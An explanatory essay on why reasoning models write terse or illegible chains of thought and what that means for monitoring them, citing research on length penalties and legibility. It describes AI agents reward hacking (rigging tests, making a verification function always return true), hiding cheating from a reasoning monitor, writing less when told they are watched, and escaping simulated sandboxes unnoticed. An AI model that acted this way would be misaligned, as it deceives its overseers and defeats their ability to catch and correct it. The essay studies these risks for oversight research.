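# Terse shorthand in AI chains of thought: reasoning a model needs and its readers cannot follow

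## What written reasoning does for a model and for the people who read it

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its answer and reads as it continues. Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, now do much of the hard mathematics and programming that people give to AI, and they need this text to get hard problems right. People also read it, or have other models read it, because it is often the best available evidence of what a system is doing and why. Much of the text is in ordinary language, but some is in shorthand, with dropped words, abbreviations, symbols or private labels in place of full sentences.

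OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) includes a short example from a model that had to make a piece of software's failing tests pass. Part of its reasoning ran: "Depurate differently: Check test expectation: new build, succession randomization, verify rows, columns". "Depurate" is a rare English word for "purify", but the model may have meant "debug", as the Spanish *depurar* can. "Succession" is a counter in the software. An outside reader can only guess whether "succession randomization" is an item to check or something that happens during the test.

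The model still found the conflict within a few lines. The test expects the counter to be zero after a new build, but a function in the software raises it by one. The model then made the test pass by replacing the check with an empty statement, without fixing the conflict. The closest its reasoning comes to a warning is the phrase "or test adapted to behavior", at the end of a line about a proper fix.

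However, OpenAI had trained this model with a penalty for reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating. The penalty is a good explanation for why the reasoning doesn't admit to cheating, but it may or may not explain the grammar.

### How a model writes its reasoning and reads it back

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short units such as a word, part of a word, a few digits, or a punctuation mark. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token it could write next. It picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the computation, so everything it writes becomes input for what it writes afterwards.

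In *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, Andresen compares a model's written reasoning to scratch paper. Someone multiplying 8,734 by 6,892 mentally can easily work out that 8,734 × 2 = 17,468, but then has to remember that number while working out 8,734 × 90. Writing it down removes the need to remember it. A model is in a similar position because it can do only so much computation before it must produce the next token. If it writes down 17,468, it can refer back to that number when it does the addition.

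The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that a model's reasoning is the same kind of text as its answer, with marker tokens separating the two. Most companies hide the reasoning from users, but people can read it in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

In late 2020, by Andresen's account, anonymous 4chan posters noticed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, could solve mathematics problems it had previously failed if they asked it to show its work first. The name "chain of thought" comes from a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought without being asked.

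In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, each time writing a chain of thought and an answer, and a program scores the attempts. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely and the tokens in low-scoring attempts less likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends only on the final result, such as whether a number matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. Formally, the model draws a chain of thought z from π(z | x), where x is the problem and π gives the model's probabilities. It then draws an answer y from π(y | x, z), and training adjusts the model to raise the average reward R(x, y).

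The model samples the chain of thought z, but R does not take z as an input, so z can affect the reward only by changing which answer comes next. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* therefore describes the training as a search for chains of thought that make a high-reward answer more probable. In its example, an agent can either write a genuine fix for some software or rig the tests. Once the agent has written that the job seems hard and that it might skip some tests, rigging them becomes more likely than a genuine fix: p(hack | chain of thought) > p(genuine fix | chain of thought).

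This scheme does not reward clarity, so a fragment that no outsider can parse gets full credit if it moves the model toward the right answer. Some developers also add a length penalty, which lowers the reward as the chain of thought gets longer.

Baker and colleagues argue that models reason in English because they first learn from an enormous body of human writing. The reasoning that helps them most is therefore likely to be in human language too, and training will reinforce it if understandable reasoning really is the most useful kind. Andresen argues instead that a chain of thought works equally well whether or not people can read it. That seems right about the reward but a little too strong about the model. A model that learned from human text has learned what usually follows an ordinary English sentence, and it may lose some of that help when it abandons ordinary English. How much it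 loses, and whether brevity makes up for the loss, are empirical questions.

### What a monitor needs from the text

A monitor is a person or a model that reads an AI system's reasoning or actions to detect errors and misconduct. Monitors are needed because AI systems increasingly work as agents on long tasks with little supervision, and developers cannot guarantee that they will behave as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as now commonly used as monitors. The monitoring model may see the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, and it aims to block harmful actions before they take effect. Investigators may also need a record of what the monitor saw to work out how an incident happened.

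Monitors look for honest mistakes as well as bad intent. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), adds attempts at unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. In programming, an unapproved strategy is often reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of completing the task. Baker and colleagues found agents that wrote stubs instead of implementations, read the expected values from the test files, or rewrote a verification function so that it always returned true. Such edits can look unremarkable in a large codebase, and OpenAI considers it impractical for a person to review ten thousand lines of code written by a more skilled programmer. Checking the reasoning can be much faster than reviewing the code when the reasoning contains a phrase like "Let's hack".

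But the text is only useful if the monitor can work out from it what each step does, what the model decided and why. Next to the "depurate" trace, OpenAI shows one from an agent trained without the penalty. That agent wrote that it could define a function to skip all the tests, gave an unimplemented component as the excuse, and resolved to add the function to a configuration file. It was also cheating, but a monitor could see the step, the decision and the excuse in a few lines of plain English. In the "depurate" trace, a patient reader can make out most of the steps but not the decision. The text leaves two options open, repairing the software or altering the test, and the agent then does one of them without saying why.

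A monitor that could also see the agent's edits would have detected the misbehaviour much more easily, and OpenAI notes that the trick was possible only because the experiment restricted the monitor to the reasoning. Reading the chain of thought is one safeguard among several. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends investing more in it but says that it misses some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does.

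### Necessary, legible, complete and faithful

People who discuss chains of thought often run together four properties that can vary separately.

Reasoning is *necessary* if the model would fail the task, or do clearly worse, without writing it. This depends on the model and the task, not on the reader. AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* explains the usual kind of check, which is to insert mistakes into the reasoning, or force the model to answer before it has finished, and see whether the answer changes. On an easy question the answer may not change, because the model could have answered without the text. The text is then a rationalisation after the fact, though it may still read well.

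Text is *legible* if a given reader, who has the question and the text, can understand it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) chose a human reader with the same language skills as the user who asked the question, and score legibility from 0 to 4. On their scale, a chain of thought in flawless Chinese gets 0 if the question was in English, while muddled or mistaken reasoning can still get 4 if the reader can follow it. They expect a measure with a human reader to give a lower bound, because a capable model might understand text that a person cannot. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that the leading developers define legibility differently, so two companies that both report legible reasoning may mean different things.

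Text is *complete*, or has full *coverage*, if it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, in any form. Emmons and colleagues ask whether a person with the user's expertise could follow the text to the model's answer without adding any non-trivial step. They score coverage separately from legibility, so an unreadable text can get full marks for coverage if an expert who decodes it finds every step there.

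The last property is whether the text is *faithful*, meaning true to what drove the model's answer. It is the hardest of the four to establish because nobody can yet translate a model's internal computation into a line of reasoning and compare it with the text, so researchers test it indirectly. In Andresen's example, they add a remark to a question saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The remark sways the model, which then gives some other justification and never mentions the professor. That justification may be legible and even a complete argument for B. Some writers use the word more broadly. For Baker and colleagues, a fully faithful chain of thought also omits no significant part of the reasoning. Shorthand is easier to discuss with a separate term for completeness, since a terse note can leave things out without misrepresenting anything.

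The multiplication from earlier shows that reasoning can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a model writes its intermediate results with letters for digits, using a for 1, b for 2 and so on, with j for 0. Then 17,468 becomes "agdfh" and 786,060 becomes "ghfjfj". If the model cannot do the multiplication without these strings, and uses them to arrive at 60,194,728, then they are necessary and faithful. They are also complete if they include every intermediate result. But a reader without the key cannot understand them. A schoolchild could read the sentence "I will multiply by each digit in turn and add up the results", but it contains none of the arithmetic.

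Unlike a cipher, real shorthand such as "Depurate differently" has no key that recovers the full text, so a reader has to rebuild the missing words from context and may get them wrong without noticing.

A common argument for monitoring chains of thought includes little explanation of why the reasoning a model needs to write down would also be legible. Korbak (2025), a researcher at OpenAI, summarized the argument in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*: on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models) "must use legible chain-of-thought as a form of working memory". This claim rests on a limit to how many steps a transformer can compute in sequence before it writes something down. That limit is a reason to expect a chain of thought, but it does not by itself show that the chain of thought will be legible. Legibility depends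 on the language the model writes in, and Korbak lists drift away from legible English among the threats to monitoring.

People often rely on writing that only they can read. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a LessWrong post, compared some of OpenAI's raw reasoning to personal notes on a phone, written in a shorthand that had evolved over the years and would probably be unreadable to anyone else. Such notes work because their writer is also their reader, and a chain of thought is likewise read first by the model that wrote it. A model may therefore need its text without that text being understandable to anyone else.

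## When written reasoning is necessary, and how that is tested

Some problems require more sequential steps than a transformer can perform before writing a token, so a model can't solve them without writing something down.

### How writing adds steps

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates what the model has computed for every token, using the previous layer's results for that token and the tokens before it. The model can process all the tokens of a question at the same time, so a longer question adds more computation but not more sequential steps. A model with L layers can therefore perform at most L sequential steps before it writes its first token, counting each layer as one step.

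Writing a token lets the chain continue, because the token comes out of the top layer and goes back in at the bottom, where another L steps can build on it. A model that writes T tokens and then answers has gone through its stack T + 1 times, so its longest possible chain is L × (T + 1) steps, or roughly L × T. With 100 layers, it gets 100 steps if it answers immediately and about 100,000 if it writes a thousand tokens first. A problem that takes S steps in a row therefore requires at least S/L − 1 tokens before the answer.

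Repeated squaring is a problem of this kind. The sequence starts with 2, and each later number is the remainder when the square of the previous one is divided by 323: 2, 4, 16, 256, 290, 120, 188. With a small divisor like 323 the sequence soon starts to repeat, but with a very large one whose factors are unknown, nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. A model that has to give the thousandth number without writing any working will run out of layers. If it writes each number down, it only has to do one squaring at a time.

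Other long calculations have shortcuts. Adding up 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps, but a machine that can do many additions at once can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. A model with enough layers might learn to do the same and answer without writing out any steps. So how much a person would need to write down is a poor guide to how much a model needs to.

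The model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens and can use them later. But each layer can use only the results of layers below it, so information from higher layers can reach lower ones only through the written tokens. Each token carries little information, at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

### What the theorems establish

Complexity theorists sort problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input size and a gate can take a majority vote of its inputs. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. With a chain of thought, they can solve problems from classes that most theorists believe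 are much larger.

How much written reasoning extends the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on how much the model may write, as Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). Let n be the length of the input. If the number of written tokens grows only like the logarithm of n, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to n, the model can recognise any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one pass. A transformer that answers immediately cannot recognise every regular language, unless a standard conjecture is false. If the number of tokens can grow as any polynomial in n, transformers can solve every problem in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises this result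 as capturing P exactly.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and low numerical precision can, by writing T tokens, solve any problem that a circuit with T logic gates can solve. In the proof, the model evaluates one gate per token. It looks up the values it has already written for the gate's inputs, computes the output, and writes it as the next token. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems that are hard to do in parallel, including repeated squaring, and found that a chain of thought greatly raised accuracy, especially for models with few layers.

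These theorems have three limits. They describe what happens as inputs grow without end, while a real model gets questions of ordinary length and may have more than enough layers to handle them. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. And the gap between TC⁰ and the larger classes is widely believed but unproven. These limits don't cast doubt on the basic argument, but they mean that nobody can tell from a theorem whether a particular model needs to write in order to answer a particular chemistry question.

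### Why the text need not be readable

The serial argument does not depend on what the tokens look like. In Li and colleagues' construction, the chain of thought is a string of zeros and ones, and only a reader with the circuit diagram could follow it.

Suppose a model reasons in clear English, using one set of tokens for reasoning and another for questions and answers. If we then shuffle the labels of the reasoning tokens, so that "carry" appears as "teapot" and "therefore" as "gravel", and shuffle the tables the model uses to read and write tokens in the same way, the model does the same internal computation and gives the same answers with the same probabilities. It needs its written reasoning exactly as much as before, but that reasoning is now gibberish to everyone else.

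The argument implies a minimum number of tokens but not what form they must take. If models reason readably because they first learned from human text, as Baker and colleagues argue, then further training can change that, whereas the limit on serial steps is built into the architecture.

Even text with no content can help a model solve some problems. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers on artificial tasks and had them write a row of dots where the reasoning would go. One task was to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to a multiple of ten. With the dots, the models solved problems they could not solve when they had to answer immediately.

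The dots can't have added serial steps. Every dot is known in advance, so reading it back adds no information, and the longest chain of steps is still L. But each dot gives the model another place to compute in parallel. A list of 12 numbers contains 66 pairs, and a model with 66 spare positions could check each pair at its own position for a third number that completes the sum. Pfau and colleagues expect filler tokens to help when the answer depends on whether some combination exists and the model can check the combinations independently, but filler tokens would not help with repeated squaring.

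Learning to use the dots was also hard for the models. Pfau and colleagues had to train them on worked examples in which the reasoning was already split into independent parts, because examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not work. This makes it less likely that ordinary training would produce the same ability by accident, although the evidence comes only from small models from 2024.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the joint paper from July 2025, also claims, as Korbak's talk does, that sufficiently difficult tasks force a transformer to use its chain of thought as working memory. The paper distinguishes this necessity from a propensity to think out loud, a model's tendency to write down its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. On easy tasks, a monitor can rely only on this propensity.

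The argument works only if "difficult" means "requiring many steps in a row", and misconduct is often not difficult in that sense. Fixing a piece of software may take thousands of steps, but deciding to rig the tests may take very few, and the model could fit those within its layers while writing about something else. According to Live Science's *AI could soon think in ways we don't even understand*, the researchers behind the argument themselves warn that even on hard tasks the visible reasoning may look benign while the incriminating part stays hidden. The argument therefore guarantees only that a model that succeeds at the hard part of a task will have written something about that part. The text may still omit what a monitor cares about, or the monitor may be unable to read it.

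### Testing whether a model needs its text

The most direct test is to stop the model from writing any reasoning and see how much worse it does. With an open-weight model, researchers can close the reasoning section before the model writes anything. With other models, they usually have to ask for an immediate answer and discard any attempt that contains reasoning. The score without reasoning is the model's no-CoT capability, and the gap between this and its normal score shows how much the model depends on written reasoning.

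This doesn't reveal which parts of the text matter. To find out, researchers alter a chain of thought the model has already produced, for example by cutting it short, as described earlier. They can also sample many unaltered chains of thought for the same question and check whether a feature of the text correlates with correct answers. Altering the text can show that it has an effect, but may put the model in a situation that never occurred in training. Sampling avoids that problem but only shows correlation.

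Arun Jose used both methods in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), the most direct study so far of whether models need reasoning that people cannot read. He gave 14 models the 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models that had learned to imitate R1's output. Jose split each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had each chunk graded for legibility, with higher scores meaning less legible text.

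Every reasoning model Jose tested, except the Claude models, sometimes wrote illegible text and then returned to clear prose for its answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegibly, which suggests that reinforcement learning is the cause. Model size made little difference. Chains of thought usually began very legibly and became much less legible later. The models also wrote more illegible text on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for the longer chains of thought those questions produced.

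Much of this text is not shorthand. In one example, R1 is asked how many products can form when a strong base reacts with bromobenzene that has a heavy hydrogen atom next to the bromine. It starts in full sentences. A chunk that scores 3 is partly condensed but still recognisable as chemistry. A chunk that scores 7 contains phrases like "sulfuric Isaac", and at 8 the model writes "Mom likes y'all base abstracts" shortly before settling on two products, although the textbook mechanism gives three. A reader can restore the missing words in the condensed passage, but there is no obvious way to turn the later phrases back into chemistry. Jose considers text that scores above 5 difficult to monitor, so his results apply most directly to gibberish, and shorthand scores low on his scale.

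### What happened when Jose removed the illegible text

Jose tested whether the illegible text helped QwQ answer by cutting its chains of thought where a chunk first scored 6 or more for illegibility. QwQ did much worse when he gave it back only the legible beginning, closed the reasoning section, and made it answer.

The paper's abstract reports a 53% drop in accuracy, while Jose's own summary of the paper reports a 36% increase in incorrect answers. The two figures are consistent if the first is a relative fall and the second is in percentage points, which would mean accuracy fell from about 68% to about 32%. That is plausible, since QwQ normally gets around 65% on this test. If errors had instead risen by 36% in relative terms, accuracy would have fallen from about 40% to 19%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Most likely, about 36 more answers in every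 hundred were wrong after the cut, leaving QwQ not far above chance.

One objection is that the cut made the input off-policy, meaning unlike what QwQ would have produced itself. QwQ wrote the legible beginning, but it would rarely have stopped there and answered. Jose expects some loss from this, and points to earlier work in which training on paraphrased reasoning lowered performance by about 3–4%. That intervention was different and gentler, so the effect could be larger here. Still, a loss of 36 points seems too large to come only from unfamiliar input.

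A more serious problem is that the cut removed everything after the first illegible chunk, including any later passages that were clear and all the serial steps that the remaining tokens would have allowed. Losing these could lower accuracy even if the model did not need the illegible text. One useful control would be to cut fully legible chains of thought at the same points and compare the losses in accuracy. Another would be to keep the later text but replace its illegible passages with either filler or a plain rewriting. Without such a control, the experiment is good evidence that QwQ needed to continue its reasoning, but weak evidence that it needed the illegible words.

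In his other test, Jose sampled 100 answers from QwQ for every question and measured the correlation between legibility and correctness within each question. The correlation was positive on some questions and negative on others, and averaged r = 0.061, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness.

So on a given question, QwQ does about as well when it reasons legibly as when it doesn't. This makes it unlikely that illegible reasoning is a superior method that the model saves for hard problems. This result is compatible with the result of the cut, because a model can need to write something without needing to write it illegibly. The comparison may be confounded, though. If QwQ tends to lapse into illegible text when an attempt is going badly, and that text then helps it recover, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

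### Artefact, vestige or code

Jose considers three explanations for the illegible text. It could be a meaningless artefact of unstable training. It could be vestigial, with tokens that help the model without containing its reasoning. Or it could be a hidden code, in which words that look like nonsense to others have meaning for the model.

Jose finds the hidden code unlikely, and the evidence supports him. If QwQ had learned a denser and more powerful language, the attempts that used it should have succeeded more often, but they did not. The Claude models also performed very well with legible reasoning, although Jose notes that they may have had less reinforcement learning of this kind. A weaker form of the idea remains plausible, because a few odd words seem to have a stable use, such as "watchers" for human overseers in OpenAI's o3. A monitor that knew such words could pick them out from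 the noise. Jose's test might also miss a code that works no better than English, since he only looked for an advantage.

If the illegible text were purely an artefact, removing it should not reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell, which counts against that explanation, but the evidence is limited because the cut removed more than the illegible words. Training may damage the model's writing in long chains of thought while leaving some sound reasoning in the damaged passages, in which case the cut removed both. The artefact explanation is therefore more plausible than Jose suggests.

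Jose favours the vestigial explanation. Outcome-based reinforcement learning gives credit to every token in a successful attempt, including those that contributed nothing to the answer. If a strange word appears just before the model moves to a better line of thought in several successful attempts, training will make the word more likely in that place. The model may then come to rely on it as a cue, even though it has no meaning that anyone could translate. Jose connects this to work which found that ignoring the 80% of tokens the model was least uncertain about could improve the result of training, and that the most important tokens were those that led from one line of reasoning to another. Training might then strengthen these tokens and neglect the words around them.

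On this account, illegible tokens, like Pfau and colleagues' dots, give the model room to compute without describing the computation. But the model chooses each strange word, whereas the dots are fixed in advance, so the word can carry a little information back to the model's first layer. It could work as a cue or a bookmark, and it could extend a serial computation, which the dots could not do.

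The vestigial account fits the near-zero correlation and, loosely, the increase on harder questions, but Jose did not test it against the alternatives. One test would be to replace individual strange words with random ones. Accuracy should fall if the model uses those words as cues, and hardly change if they have no function. If the vestigial account is right, illegible text has no advantage over legible text, so developers could train models to write clearly with little loss in performance. Jose warns that such training might instead teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but no longer matches what it is doing.

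It is also unclear how well the findings would replicate. The truncation and sampling experiments both used only one model, QwQ. Outside companies host many open-weight models, and text can also degrade into nonsense as it gets longer if a host runs the model incorrectly or uses a setting that makes it choose improbable tokens too often. Such faults would not easily explain why the models become coherent again in their final answers, so they may not fully explain the gibberish. A replication on carefully checked installations, with the developers' recommended sampling settings, would resolve much of this uncertainty. Until then, the rate of gibberish in Jose's sample may not reflect how often these models produce it when they run correctly.

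### Models that need to write less

The models in Jose's study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models need to write less. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.

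Both figures estimate difficulty, and a student's minutes can't be converted into a model's serial steps. A student may spend much of the 40 minutes finding the right idea, which a model might recognise at once from similar problems in its training data. Other parts may have shortcuts that a model can compute in parallel. The measure is still useful for oversight, because it shows how much work a model can now do without writing out any reasoning for people to read. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test that also puts Astra far ahead, with odds of doing a reasoning task without a chain of thought 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved half the tasks in such a test, Astra would solve about 90%.

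One cause is that the underlying models have become better at predicting text. Developers measure this by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that comes next. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and that some changes to the architecture have the same effect. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

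Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity on its main evaluation set: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a more recent model that began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%. OpenAI identifies GPT-4's level as the point where models could first use a chain of thought productively. The improvement that made written reasoning useful has thus continued until models can skip more of it.

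In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence beyond OpenAI's account of its own models that perplexity and no-CoT ability are strongly correlated, and asked all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their models. Since perplexity is close to a general measure of how capable a base model is, developers cannot easily make better models without also increasing their no-CoT ability.

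Developers have more choice over architecture. Astra uses recurrent depth, which sends the results of a later layer back to an earlier one before the model writes a token. The serial argument assumed that results could return to earlier layers only through written tokens. If a model runs 100 layers twice, it can do about 200 steps per token, which halves the minimum number of tokens for a given problem. With enough loops, the minimum could fall to zero. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes a proof that looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, using the same number of iterations.

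Astra seems to be a long way from that. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September 2026 that the depth of computation in its current leading models, Astra included, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This implies that a model still gets only a modest number of steps before it has to write. It also suggests that extra depth is not the only reason for the jump from 6 minutes to 40, and that better prediction probably accounts for a good part of it. Understanding AI reports that critics, including Korbak, are more worried about later models, which they fear will use more loops and write less, in a form that is harder to interpret.

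A model can need less written reasoning without that reasoning becoming harder to read. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes Astra's documentation, which reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. A monitor would get that result if the reasoning were in impenetrable shorthand, if it were clear but didn't mention the misbehaviour, or if there were hardly any of it. A better reader can help only in the first case, so the three cases call for different remedies.

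How much models tend to write is also changing. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching, according to 凤凰网科技. If they still do their tasks equally well, they didn't need the missing text. The UK institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and recent models did this better than earlier ones. OpenAI's study calls this ability CoT controllability, and found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it. Models still struggle to keep this up when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The institute tested only explicit instructions, so its result doesn't show how often models leave content out unprompted.

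With less reasoning to read, monitors have to rely more on actions, which are also becoming less informative. The institute had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos refused to try, which were 64% of its total. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

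Even so, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and the institute still considers monitoring useful when misconduct is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning. Astra can often answer easier problems directly, but it still has to write out its reasoning on harder ones. That reasoning is shorter than earlier models' and may be harder to follow.

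## How pressure for short reasoning produces shorthand

Developers pay for every token a model writes, and users wait for it. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (Hristov, 2026) cites figures from August 2026 in which reasoning made up about 85% of the tokens generated by the open-weight model GLM 5.2 and 75% of those generated by Claude Fable 5. Developers therefore have good reason to want shorter reasoning, and one simple way to get it is to penalize length in the training reward.

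### One update with a length penalty

The simplest penalised reward is R = c − λn, where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, n is the number of tokens, and λ is a small constant. Suppose λ is 0.0002, so that the penalty for 5,000 tokens cancels the reward for a correct answer. The model attempts a problem four times. Three attempts are correct and use 1,000, 600 and 500 tokens, and the fourth is wrong and uses 400.

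Training then compares each attempt with the others in its group. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technical report on its model of that name, defines an attempt's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward. Training reinforces attempts with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one. The average reward in this group is 0.625.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if λ were 0 |
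|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.80 | +0.175 | +0.25 |
| Correct, 600 tokens | 0.88 | +0.255 | +0.25 |
| Correct, 500 tokens | 0.90 | +0.275 | +0.25 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.08 | −0.705 | −0.75 |

Without the penalty, the three correct attempts would have the same advantage. With it, the 500-token attempt has an advantage 57% larger than the 1,000-token one. DeepSeek's formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so training reinforces each token of the 500-token attempt about three times as strongly as each token of the 1,000-token one. Correctness still matters most in this group, since the shortest attempt is wrong and training strongly discourages it.

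Length matters more once the model reliably solves a problem. If the fourth attempt had also been correct, the average reward would have been 0.875 and the 1,000-token attempt would have had an advantage of −0.075. Training would then make a correct, and perhaps very clear, chain of thought less likely only because the others were shorter. If all four attempts had been wrong, each reward would have been 1 lower than if all four had been correct, but the advantages would have been the same, so the model learns to stop early on problems it can't solve. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common variant that avoids this by giving every wrong answer a reward of 0, whatever its length.

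Like the reward without a length penalty, R has no term for whether a reader can understand the reasoning. If the 500-token attempt is the 600-token attempt with its verbs and articles removed, it earns 0.02 more, even if no one else can follow it. Many training recipes include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the probabilities of an earlier version of itself. This indirectly favours ordinary language, because the earlier version mostly wrote that way. But DeepSeek's report notes that in mathematics a weak KL penalty, or none, can give better results.

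People who design a shorthand on purpose tend to notice when it becomes unreadable, but a length penalty includes no rule to keep shorthand readable. *Telegraph English* (2026) presents a shorthand for compressing prompts, with about 40 symbols that each have a single meaning. Its designers limited it to three symbols in a row after even GPT-4 could not interpret denser chains in early versions.

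The larger λ is, the more accuracy the model will give up for a shorter response. At 0.0002, cutting 100 tokens adds 0.02 to the reward, so the average reward rises as long as the chance of a correct answer falls by less than two percentage points. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a run with λ at 0.005, which is 25 times as large. The run used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. After 50 training steps, the average response had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Those figures imply that the average reward still rose, from about 0.15 to 0.21.

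Researchers have since refined the penalty to protect accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a method that penalises only correct attempts, based on their length relative to other correct attempts at the same question. *LEASH* (2026) raises λ when responses exceed a target length and lowers it when they are shorter, and reports reasoning that is 60% shorter with competitive performance. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2025), by Li, Duo and colleagues at Xiaomi and Peking University, applies the penalty only to problems where every attempt is correct, and only to attempts longer than the median. This method cut average length by 19% with a 0.3-point loss of accuracy, and by 37.5% with a 2.7-point loss. These refinements help the model stay accurate, but they don't reward it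 for keeping its reasoning readable.

### Prompts, budgets and edited traces

The easiest way to get short reasoning from a model is to ask for it, which requires no length penalty. *Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompting method in which the model reasons step by step but keeps each step to five words at most. Xu and colleagues modelled it on the way people jot down only what they need. One of their examples asks how many lollipops Jason gave away if he had 20 and now has 12. The ordinary chain of thought spends several sentences on Jason, his friend Denny and the initial number of lollipops. The Chain of Draft version is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

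On GSM8K, Chain of Draft cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses from 190 tokens to 40, and its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 91.4%. GPT-4o's results were similar. Both models had a few worked examples in their prompts. Without them, Claude scored only 65.5%, compared with 61.9% when it answered immediately and 90.4% with an ordinary chain of thought. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had seen little or no reasoning in this style during training.

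Developers can also set a token budget and reward the model for landing close to it. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes a failed attempt to use budgets to produce reasoning that works but that people can't read. When every problem had a budget of 50 tokens, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write almost exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful reasoning in them. In one problem, runner A covers 200 metres in 18 seconds and beats B by 7 seconds, and the model had to find the gap in metres. It wrote that the speeds "are known" and then stated three times that the answer was 14, when the correct answer is 56.

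The researchers also lowered the budget gradually. Responses settled at about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text stayed generally legible. So pressure for brevity doesn't automatically produce shorthand, at least in a small model. However, a budget is a different kind of pressure from a length penalty, and the original version of this reward also penalised responses for being too short, which encouraged padding.

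A third option is to shorten existing chains of thought and train on the results. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related technique, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour one over the other. A model trained on edited text can pick up the editor's style as well as the shorter length, so if the editor wrote in fragments, the model may too.

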